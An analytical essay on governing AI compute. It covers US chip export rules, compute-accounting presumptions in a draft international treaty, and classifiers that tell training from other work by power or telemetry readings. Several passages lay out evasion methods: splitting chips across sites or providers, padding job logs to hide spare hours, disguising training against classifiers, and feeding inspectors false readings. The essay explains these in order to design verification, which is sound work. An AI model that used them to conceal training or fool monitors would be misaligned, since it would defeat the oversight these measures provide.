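An operator might try to stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. BIS therefore added up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has three sites, each with 300 H100s that serve Chinese companies. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, which is under the limit on its own. If the sites are linked, their combined capacity is 14.2 million and the operator's next chip purchase needs a license.

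Whether sites are linked depends partly on how the operator runs them, which the operator can change. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves the listed customers from the rest. The threshold and the method of adding up capacity may also change, since BIS will accept public comments until January 19, 2027, and the firm considers both key issues for comment.

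A customer can also divide its work. According to the firm, BIS adds up capacity within a data center or a linked group. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,000 chips without any provider exceeding the limit. Training one model across all ten might arguably link the sites, but the providers would have no obvious way to know it was happening.

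#### What the seller has to know

A seller needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of the use at the time of the transaction. US export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer it from a person deliberately avoiding the facts. A chip seller therefore gains little by not asking what a suspicious buyer intends to do, but is in a much better position if it asks and receives a plausible lie.

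BIS tries to limit such lies by making companies look into their customers. The rule, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. Corporate ownership leaves records outside the data center, in company registries, contracts and bank accounts, so an investigator can trace a Singaporean subsidiary to a Chinese parent without knowing anything about its software.

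According to the same passage, the restrictions aim to hinder companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Yet the license requirement, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not depend on training. It would cover a Chinese bank running a finished fraud-detection model on 800 rented H100s as well as a Chinese laboratory training a frontier model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier tried a more precise test in its *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, which warned cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if they were helping a company from a country of concern train a model with export-controlled weights. The Commerce Department never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 BIS removed the category of controlled weights. A provider now mainly has to establish who the customer is and how many chips it gets, which is easier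 than finding out what the customer is training.

One exception depends on the workload: qualifying commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, are exempt, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). This spares a large and mostly harmless use of AI chips. It also gives customers a reason to claim that use, because a customer who says it is training a shopping recommender can rent capacity that a customer training a language model cannot. The provider then has to work out whether the claim is true, a technical problem that customer checks do not solve.

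#### Later changes of use

The rule also applies when a data center moves from a permitted use to providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to the listed companies, because a seller's knowledge at the time of sale would not help much if the buyer could change customers a month later. It relies on an existing legal definition, which treats a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country as an "in-country transfer" that can need a license, as a sale can. Morrison Foerster says the clause binds whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

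Even if the owner of the weather cluster really did buy its chips for forecasting, it would still need permission before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. This is a stronger protection than a duty to report the change afterward.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". Earlier guidance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in May, allowed bona fide operators, until further notice, to keep using chips they already had. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may well object to the new deadline. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

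The same BIS rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, because the government sees a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will be diverted. It exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, as long as the seller reports the transaction. Officials controlled the hardware by destination and buyer where they trusted statements about use least.

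### Certified uses in the January 2026 chip rule

Ten months earlier, BIS had tried to control use through the paperwork for a chip sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials had presumed that they would refuse these licenses. They now decide case by case if the chips score below 21,000 TPP, their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter certifies various facts. Several of these concern use:

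- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon purposes, and no prohibited party will have remote access to them.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its customers, which the exporter must describe to BIS.
- The exporter has listed every intended cloud customer that is in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
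- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees, and will not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on them.

The customer list is close to a pure use-based declaration. The government receives the names before any chip leaves the United States, including those of people who will never own or touch the hardware. The condition on weights goes further, because it applies to the product of the computing after the job is finished.

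But BIS gets this information indirectly. The cloud customers tell the Chinese buyer who they are and what they want, the buyer tells the exporter, and the exporter tells BIS. The list also includes only intended customers, and the buyer's business may change within months.

The rule requires independent testing of claims about the hardware. Before export, a laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale, and a Chinese company may not control it. BIS requires no independent test of claims about customers and purposes, although it promises to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely by whatever methods it considers appropriate. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, but it has no comparable test for what a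 customer in another country will do with the chip next year.

### What happens when plans change

A use-based duty begins when the use does, so an owner who plans no such use has nothing to declare. The obvious remedy, in case the plan changes, is a change-of-use notice, which requires the operator to report before or soon after a cluster starts work that meets the trigger. The American draft of 2024 had a version of this in its quarterly reports, which covered the next six months. The November 2026 rule is stricter because the operator needs a license before starting the work.

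The notice has to come early to be useful. If operators reported changes only at the end of each quarter, the other parties might hear of a forbidden 70-hour run on the weather cluster almost three months after it had finished. But requiring cloud providers to report every change in advance would be unworkable, because their mix of jobs changes by the hour. In practice, the rule also needs a minimum size, in chips or FLOP, below which a change doesn't have to be reported.

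Change-of-use notices, even well-timed ones, are much more valuable as additions to a register of clusters than as a replacement for one. Suppose the government with the weather cluster sends no notice all year. If the cluster is registered, the other parties can take the silence to mean that the forecasting continues, and can send inspectors to check. Under a purely use-based rule, they may not know the cluster exists. They could not tell from silence alone whether a government had no large clusters, had ten that all forecast the weather, or was training a banned model.

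### Training in stages

Developers can also keep a use below its threshold by describing it as several smaller ones. The 2024 draft made this possible by counting operations per training run. Three stages of 4 × 10^25 operations would each have stayed below its limit, though the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

The European and Californian laws instead count compute cumulatively. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The European law includes activities meant to improve the model before its release, such as generating synthetic training data. Both laws would therefore count the three stages together as one model.

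It is harder to add up the computing used to train a model when different companies carry out the stages. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies another's model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. If two companies modified a model in turn, each using a quarter as much computing as the original training, both would seem to escape that test, though together they would have used half as much. A lower threshold would cover them, but it would also cover many firms that make small adjustments to free models.

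Cumulative counting also requires a reliable history of the model. An inspector who finds records of three jobs on a cluster cannot add them together without knowing that each job started from the parameters the previous one produced. The developer knows whether the jobs are linked and may have reason to hide it. Bank reporting has the same problem because customers can split a large deposit into small ones. Congress made it a crime to do this to avoid a report, and prosecutors can prove the offense because the bank keeps a record of each deposit.

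### Reports from cloud providers

Cloud providers could take the bank's role. A provider knows who pays for the chips, how many the customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days cannot have performed more than about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision. A law could require providers to report any customer whose rentals could have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and officials could then ask that customer what the computing was for. Providers would not have to read anyone's data, and a customer who failed to declare a use would still appear in the reports. If all providers reported to one office, officials could also notice a company that had rented 700 chips from each of ten providers.

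The United States has considered a narrower duty. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who train large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024 that would also have required providers to verify foreign customers' identities, but it appears never to have finalized the rule.

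Third-party reporting is the best answer to the objection that a use-based rule depends on developers declaring their own uses. It works less well for the developers who matter most, because several of the largest own their data centers and would be reporting on themselves. National governments can partly make up for this by demanding a company's internal records, fining it for false statements and protecting employees who report it, as SB 53 does. These powers make a use-based trigger reasonable in domestic law.

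Parties to an international agreement cannot subpoena one another's ministries. In the weather dispute, one government owns and runs the cluster and employs both the forecasters and the health officials who use it. No outside provider has billing records for the cluster, so the other states would have only that government's account of when the forecasting stopped and what replaced it.

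## Counting undocumented compute as training

If undocumented compute counted as training, the lack of outside evidence in the weather dispute would count against the government. The government would have to declare the cluster because of its capacity, as under a capability-based rule, and then show what the chips had done. An operator with good records could get lighter treatment, such as fewer inspections, while one with poor records would face the restrictions meant for AI developers.

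The EU's AI Act also contains a rebuttable presumption, but it is a presumption that a model is powerful, based on a known amount of training. The presumption here is that training took place, based on missing records, so its reliability depends heavily on how complete an operator's records can be.

### Why the burden would fall on the operator

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. In some agreements each state has both roles. They list the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims as one difficulty, and the weather cluster illustrates it. An inspector can prove that the chips trained a large model with one piece of strong evidence, such as a saved copy of the model with the log of the run that produced it, but proving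 that they did not requires accounting for all the time in which they could have. An inspector who has checked 90 percent of the hours still knows little, because a dishonest operator would have done the training in the other 10 percent.

The Prover also holds most of the evidence. According to Harack and colleagues, states can use satellites and intelligence operations to learn the broad outline of one another's activities, such as investment in chips and power, but they cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation. If doubts are resolved in the Prover's favor, its best strategy is to keep few records and disclose little. Presuming that undocumented compute was used for training makes that strategy work against the Prover, because missing records then count against the party that could have kept them.

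Compute accounting lets an operator show that no training took place by documenting the jobs that the chips did run. This avoids the difficulty of proving a negative, which an honest government would seem to face as well. An inspector can check each claim the operator makes about those jobs. If the jobs add up to everything the cluster could have done, it had no capacity left for anything else.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, place this check within a larger scheme. They divide verification into four subgoals:

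- confirm that trained models and their outputs came about as the operator claims;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require;
- confirm that the operator has accounted for the use of known AI data centers;
- confirm that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

Compute accounting serves the data-center subgoal. The inspector takes the capacity on the register, multiplies it by the length of the period and subtracts what the operator can document:

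undocumented compute = available capacity − documented jobs − confirmed downtime

Scheduler logs, billing records and evidence that chips stood idle could all support entries in this account. Baker and colleagues also propose sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing the cluster did. Inspectors could then compare that estimate with the total for the declared jobs.

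If nobody checks that the declared jobs took place, an operator can fill every gap in the account with invented ones. An operator can also overstate the time a real job needed. For example, it could report that a permitted simulation kept 20,000 H100s busy for 60 days when efficient software would have finished in 58. The two spare days are long enough for a training run that the MIRI draft forbids, but the account would show no gap. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently a given job can run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list making these estimates among the open research problems. They also discuss how to keep the account accurate when a cluster performs the same operations more than once.

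Evidence good enough to satisfy a rival state may not be available for some years. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until researchers make substantial progress, although interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation. If states adopted a demanding presumption now, many honest operators might therefore be unable to rebut it.

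Some operators could produce the evidence but would refuse. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less safe. An intelligence agency that breaks codes on 5,000 chips would not document that work for foreign inspectors, so a strict presumption would count all of it as AI training. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this in the MIRI draft by allowing more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, though they admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

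### How small a gap is enough

The presumption needs a tolerance, since no operator can account for every second. The training limit determines how large that tolerance can be. Take a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At its peak 16-bit rate it could perform

20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

and at 40 percent utilization about 6.2 × 10^25. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would take this share of the cluster's time:

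10^24 ÷ (6.2 × 10^25) ≈ 1.6 percent

so the operator would have to document 98.4 percent of its chip-hours to rule one out. (A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.) The missing 1.6 percent comes to about 702,000 chip-hours. That could be the whole cluster for 35 hours, or 325 chips for the entire quarter.

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 702,000 chip-hours on a cluster of any size. This is a smaller share of a larger cluster's total chip-hours, so larger clusters need more complete records.

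| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Chip-hours in 90 days | Gap large enough for 10^24 FLOP | Share the operator must document | The same gap as time on the full cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 million | 32.5% | 67.5% | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 21.6 million | 3.3% | 96.7% | 70 hours |
| 20,000 | 43.2 million | 1.6% | 98.4% | 35 hours |
| 100,000 | 216 million | 0.3% | 99.7% | 7 hours |

A uniform tolerance would favor the largest operators, though it would be simpler. If every operator could leave 2 percent of its compute unexplained, the owner of 100,000 chips would be allowed about 6 × 10^24 unexplained FLOP a quarter, six times the limit.

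These percentages depend on assumptions that the parties would have to negotiate. MIRI's calculations for small clusters assume 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. A forbidden run would then take only 281,000 chip-hours, so the owner of 20,000 chips would have to document 99.35 percent of the quarter's chip-hours. The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Even at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, the full cluster would reach that limit in three and a half hours, or 0.16 percent of the quarter. With the same precision and utilization, a training limit of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, would allow 16 percent to go undocumented.

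The accounting period also matters, because developers can save a partly trained model and resume training later. An operator that left just under 1.6 percent of its compute unexplained in each of four quarters could put nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP into one model without exceeding the tolerance in any quarter. Gaps would have to carry over from quarter to quarter, which lowers the tolerance for 20,000 chips to 0.4 percent over a full year. An operator with several clusters could also move the model between them, so gaps would have to be added up across sites.

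#### What this asks of large civilian operators

Documenting 99.7 percent of the time on 100,000 chips is hard even for an honest company. Chips fail, jobs crash, and machines wait for repairs or for the next customer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s and reported that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went into effective training, which it considered a good result. On a cluster of 16,384 chips, a forbidden run would fit into 2 percent of a quarter. The company would therefore need evidence of its downtime as well as its work. Power readings could help, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one, but somebody would have to install trusted meters first.

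A cloud provider also may not know what its customers are doing with its chips. An invoice may show that a customer paid for 325 chips from January to March, but not what the customer ran on them. If that customer refused to explain, its chip-hours alone would use up the provider's whole tolerance for undocumented compute, whether the provider owned 20,000 chips or 100,000. Providers would presumably require disclosure in their contracts. The agreement could instead keep a separate account for each customer, so that one customer's refusal did not count against the others, but a developer could then evade the limit by renting under several names.

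The MIRI limit also requires finer accounting than some proposed methods are meant to provide. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for uses involving thousands of chips for multiple months. At 40 percent utilization, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, so a run near the bottom of that range would be about four times the limit. Compute accounting looks much more practical for an agreement that restricts only the largest training runs.

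### What could follow from a gap

A presumption can be anything from a reason to ask questions to a finding of guilt, and its strength affects how much evidence it is fair to demand. In the mildest version, an unexplained gap entitles the other parties to an answer. Article XI of the MIRI draft has a suitable procedure, in which any party may raise a concern about an ambiguous situation and the state in question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. Ordinary business records should be enough at this stage, because nobody has made an accusation yet.

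If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the coalition's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council can call for a challenge inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the team, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a cluster of 20,000 H100s can complete a forbidden run in 35 hours, an hour before the government has to acknowledge the question.

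#### Adding the gap to a training total

An agreement could instead convert unexplained chip-hours into FLOP and count them toward the training limit. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, and an operator has declared a training run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP but cannot explain 500,000 chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, those hours amount to 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. They could have gone into the same model, which would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit. Verifiable records for about 80,000 of the chip-hours would be enough to bring the total back under the limit.

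Operators could submit the account with each 90-day update of the register, perhaps with a few extra weeks for late records. Once the parties had agreed on a precision and a utilization rate, the MIRI draft's technical body could decide most cases by calculation. This leaves less room for political judgment than an inquiry does, and operators can work out in advance how good their records need to be.

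But the method only works with a fairly high threshold. The MIRI draft also requires developers to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 chips reaches that threshold in 21 minutes. If undocumented time counted toward this lower threshold too, the operator would have to document 99.98 percent of the quarter to avoid being presumed to have trained without approval.

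#### Powering the chips off

Article VII, paragraph 3 of the draft instead requires the owner to power off hardware if the technical body concludes that current methods cannot give enough assurance that it is free of prohibited activities. Inspectors or approved devices must then continuously confirm that it stays off. The rule does not require a finding that the owner trained anything. Because it concerns what the chips might do next, old logs would not be enough to avoid a shutdown. The owner would need ongoing monitoring, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras or declared workloads that the technical body can rerun.

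The paragraph sets no deadline for the owner to supply such evidence and no maximum length for the shutdown. In principle, a hospital's machines could stay off for years because nobody had invented a good enough monitoring method. Paragraph 4 of the draft offers a way to avoid this by allowing the technical body to restrict the connections between chips, their speed or the precision of their arithmetic. The body might then let an owner who accepted cables too slow for training keep answering users' questions without documenting each one. This is probably the most practical form of lighter treatment, because it depends on the cluster's capabilities and requires much less information about its past use.

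The technical body makes the initial decision, but each member of the Executive Council can veto it. The United States could therefore veto an order to power off American chips, and China could do the same for Chinese ones. A challenge inspection requires consensus, so neither could be outvoted on one. A government outside the Council has neither protection. The draft partly makes up for this by giving the two powers all the information that the technical body collects and letting each run its own verification effort. Still, the presumption would be weakest against the two states with the most AI chips.

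#### Treating the gap as a violation

The strictest version treats an unexplained gap as a breach. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to do this when a party refuses to cooperate with verification. One is for the other parties to presume that it has broken the underlying rule, which they say happens in nuclear nonproliferation. The other is for the agreement to make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Missing records could be treated in either way. The gap is enough to prove a procedural violation, because it shows that the state failed to keep an adequate account, and the state can usually correct this by finding the records. But if the other parties presume that the state trained a forbidden model, they may be accusing it of something it didn't do.

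Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides whether there has been a violation, with no deadline. It can then require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

Under the draft, if unauthorized AI development exceeds the training limits, the parties must assume that its aim is artificial superintelligence, and the definition gives the accused no way to rebut this. The draft does not treat missing records as proof of training. If a rule that gaps count as training were added, a state could reason from lost log files to an attempt to build superintelligence, and from there to an airstrike. Other provisions would limit this, since protective actions require credible evidence, must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies must follow milder measures.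 But any party may take such an action, and the Council reviews it only afterward. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use for enforcement. That seems especially important if the evidence consists of missing records.

### The American presumption about advanced chips

The United States already applies a presumption of this kind to chips. Since January 2025, companies that make or package certain advanced logic chips have had to presume that the chips are for data centers and therefore fall under the strictest controls on AI hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lists the three original ways to overcome the presumption. A company could show that the chip's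 designer was on the bureau's approved list, that an approved packager was handling the chip, or that the designer met the criteria for "authorized" status.

Two of these depend on who designed the chip. The packager's route also involved evidence about the chip itself, mainly its transistor count. A packager could clear a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. A customer would find it harder to hide the extra 50 billion from the packager than to lie about how it plans to use the chip.

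Companies apply to BIS for a place on the lists, and the End-User Review Committee decides. The deadline for designers to apply was April 13, 2026, but BIS moved it to December 31, partly to give itself more time to process applications, and let applicants count as authorized for 180 days after that date. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each, so a company that can qualify can overcome the presumption with little effort.

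In November 2026, the presumption became much harder to overcome for designers in places where advanced AI chips require a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also regulates remote access by Chinese customers, reduced the number of ways to overcome it. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects factories and packagers that handle chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorized. Their remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that the US government sharply cut back the fast track through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

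The effects reached well beyond AI within days. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The presumption covers 16- and 14-nanometer manufacturing processes, which are about ten years old, and the new controls threaten supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Factories can no longer rely on the specifications their customers give them.

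A similar thing could happen with computing clusters. TSMC could refuse to ship a television chip without believing it was an AI processor, as long as it decided that shipping the chip without adequate proof was too risky. A cloud provider that faced penalties for its customers' undocumented work would have the same reason to turn away customers with unusual jobs or poor records, even if it was fairly sure they were harmless. The November rule also shows how easily a government can turn a presumption into something close to a ban. BIS kept the same presumption about the chips but removed some of the ways to disprove it.

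Presumptions are nevertheless easier to apply to chips than to workloads. A chip's design stays the same, so a laboratory can examine it again later if the first test was unclear. A cluster's past workload may leave nothing to examine if nobody recorded it at the time. A factory that cannot rebut the American presumption also only needs a license and is not accused of anything.

### The weather dispute under each rule

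The dispute over the 10,000 repurposed H100s would proceed differently under each of the three rules. In this example, each rule accompanies a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the chips ran near full load for three weeks of the 90-day period.

| Rule | What the other states must prove | What the host must prove | Result if nobody finds more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | The cluster's capacity is above the threshold | Its register entry is accurate | The cluster stays on the register, and its use remains in doubt |
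| Use-based, with a trigger at 10^24 FLOP | A training run exceeded the trigger | Nothing, until the others have made their case | The host had no duty to declare |
| Presumption for undocumented compute | The size of the gap | A verifiable use for at least 96.7 percent of the chip-hours | The gap counts as training |

Even if the government's account of the health ministry's project is true, it leaves almost all of the cluster's computing unexplained. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the ministry adapted a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a very large amount of hospital text, it needed about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The cluster could do that in 20 minutes. In three weeks at 40 percent utilization, it would have performed about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, some 1,500 times as much.

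Under the capability-based rule, a government that declared the cluster at most has to correct an outdated register entry. To show that it broke the training ban, the inspectors have to prove that a run above 10^24 FLOP took place. They have good reason to suspect one based on the arithmetic, but the government can reply that the other chips were being used to answer doctors' questions, and the inspectors would have to disprove it.

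The use-based rule puts the other states in a weaker position, because they have to prove the large run just to establish that the government should have declared anything. The unusual traffic between the chips doesn't help much, because the government admits to some training and disputes only the amount. At 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, the ministry's declared project is below even the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring, so the government can stay silent about the other three weeks. Unless the agreement gives inspectors a separate right of access, they may never have entered the building and seen the traffic.

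If undocumented compute is presumed to be training, the government has to explain how it was used. The three weeks come to about 5 million chip-hours, or 23 percent of the quarter, and the ministry's project accounts for fewer than 4,000 of them. If the rest was a service for doctors, the government should be able to prove much of it. The hospitals would have their own records of requests and answers, which inspectors could compare with the cluster's logs. Faking such a service would be laborious because the government would have to fabricate evidence in many places.

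If the government cannot produce such records, the consequences depend on which presumption the parties chose. The government might have five days to clarify before the Council considers an inspection. The technical body might add 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times the limit, to the government's training total. Or the government might have to turn the cluster off until inspectors can monitor it, or face a finding that it broke the agreement. It could have avoided much of this by asking for an exception first. The MIRI draft lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, including a presumption of approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

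Under any of these consequences, the other states would still not know what the chips did. They could not distinguish a health ministry that lost its logs when the machines changed hands from one that trained a banned model and deleted its logs. If there is a banned model, the government may already have copied it elsewhere, where it can run on far fewer chips than were in the cluster the inspectors switched off.

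## Whether training can be told from other work

How often inspectors would have to guess like this depends on how well they can tell training from other work. If they can do it cheaply and reliably, a use-based rule is enforceable and an honest operator can easily rebut a presumption. Otherwise, the parties can be sure only of installed capacity.

### The signs of training

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides the step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run examples through the model. In the backward pass, they work out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Inference consists only of forward passes.

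Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training a model on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) call this a fundamental constraint on hiding a training run, because every run must use the extra energy at some point.

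During a training run on many chips, the power draw rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange their adjustments to the model, in a cycle of about a second (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). During inference, requests arrive and finish at different times, so the power draw has no regular cycle. A weather simulation also advances in regular steps, but each chip mostly exchanges data with the chips that handle neighboring regions of the map.

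| Sign | Training | Inference | Weather simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | heavy, across the whole cluster | mostly within small groups | regular, mostly between neighboring regions |
| Power draw | regular cycle | varies with demand | often regular |
| Memory | parameters, plus several times as much working data | parameters and current requests | state of the atmosphere |
| Numerical precision | usually 16 or 8 bits | usually 16 bits or fewer | usually 64 or 32 bits |
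| Data leaving the site | little, apart from saved copies of the model | steady flow of answers | forecasts at set hours |

Training a model can take much more memory than running it. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, while running the finished model at 16-bit precision takes 2. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes in training and 140 in use. But the gap narrows when training adjusts only a small part of the model, which takes much less extra memory, or when a busy inference service fills its memory with data from customers' requests.

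Numerical precision distinguishes most physics workloads from most AI workloads, but it doesn't distinguish training from inference. It is also less useful now that weather centers train their own AI models.

Inspectors need access to the site to observe most of these signs. The traffic between a cluster's chips stays on its internal network, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, but so do plenty of other facilities, so a utility company would notice the load but could not tell from its size that the customer was running AI.

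### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing.

Suppose a forward pass over one token takes one unit of arithmetic. Generating a token then takes one unit, and training on it takes three. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer trains on only one in four of those tokens, generation takes four units for every three units of training, or 57 percent of the total. Generation probably takes up an even larger share of the time, because the model produces one token at a time and the chips are idle for much of that process while data arrives from memory.

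In reinforcement learning, developers often generate the model's attempts on one set of chips and update the model on another. An inspector who watched only the first set would see activity much like a chatbot service. The experiments on current readings described below count a recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update, a definition that excludes large parts of a reinforcement learning run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

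An agreement therefore has to say whether generating training data counts as training, as it does in the European rules for adding up a model's compute. If it counts, inspectors also need to know where a model's outputs go, because the same chips produce the same kind of text for customers as for training runs, and a power meter can't show where that text is sent.

### Classifying workloads

Cloud providers already hold some evidence of whether a customer is training a model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed providers' data policies and interviewed six providers for *Governing Through the Cloud*. Customers can hardly falsify the rental records, and providers often monitor power use and network traffic to keep their machines running well. In 2024, a customer who rented tens of thousands of closely connected AI chips was very likely training a large model, so the bill alone was a useful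 clue.

At that time, the best evidence on automatic classification came from research clusters whose users had no reason to disguise their work. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on AI jobs with ten different model designs, using data from more than 3,000 workloads. They doubted this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centers, where software and hardware vary more. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

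#### Readings from the chips themselves

Rahman and Tajdari ran a much harder test in 2026. They recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. The data cover 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to servers with eight data-center chips. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mislabeled about 3 percent of the other work as training.

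The researchers also spent five rounds disguising training and then improving the classifier. In the final round, the side hiding the training could study the classifier's inner workings. The improved classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of training hidden by disguises of this kind that were new to it. When the disguised training used several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6 percent. This is encouraging because the runs that an agreement would restrict need many chips, although no test used more than eight.

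These results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider monitoring a customer can usually trust the readings because it controls the machine. A government that runs its own cluster controls the software that reports the readings, so it could send inspectors false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware to work against an operator. Operators do not have such hardware yet, so the method is ready for domestic cloud regulation long before it is ready for verifying a treaty.

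#### A sensor on the power cable

An inspector with their own sensor does not have to trust the chip's readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was especially easy to recognize because it draws less power than the rest of the training step.

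They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise without letting it learn from that one. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it detected 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and adding a check for the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent.

The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. That would be a serious handicap in commercial competition, but it matters less when the training limit is low. With the same slowdown, the weather cluster would need between four and ten days for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP instead of 70 hours, which is a small part of a quarter.

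In November, Kimpson tried an alarm that goes off when a GPU's work differs from recordings of the work its operator declared, instead of software that recognizes training (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. On the main test day, the alarm detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and went off once in 8.8 hours of declared work.

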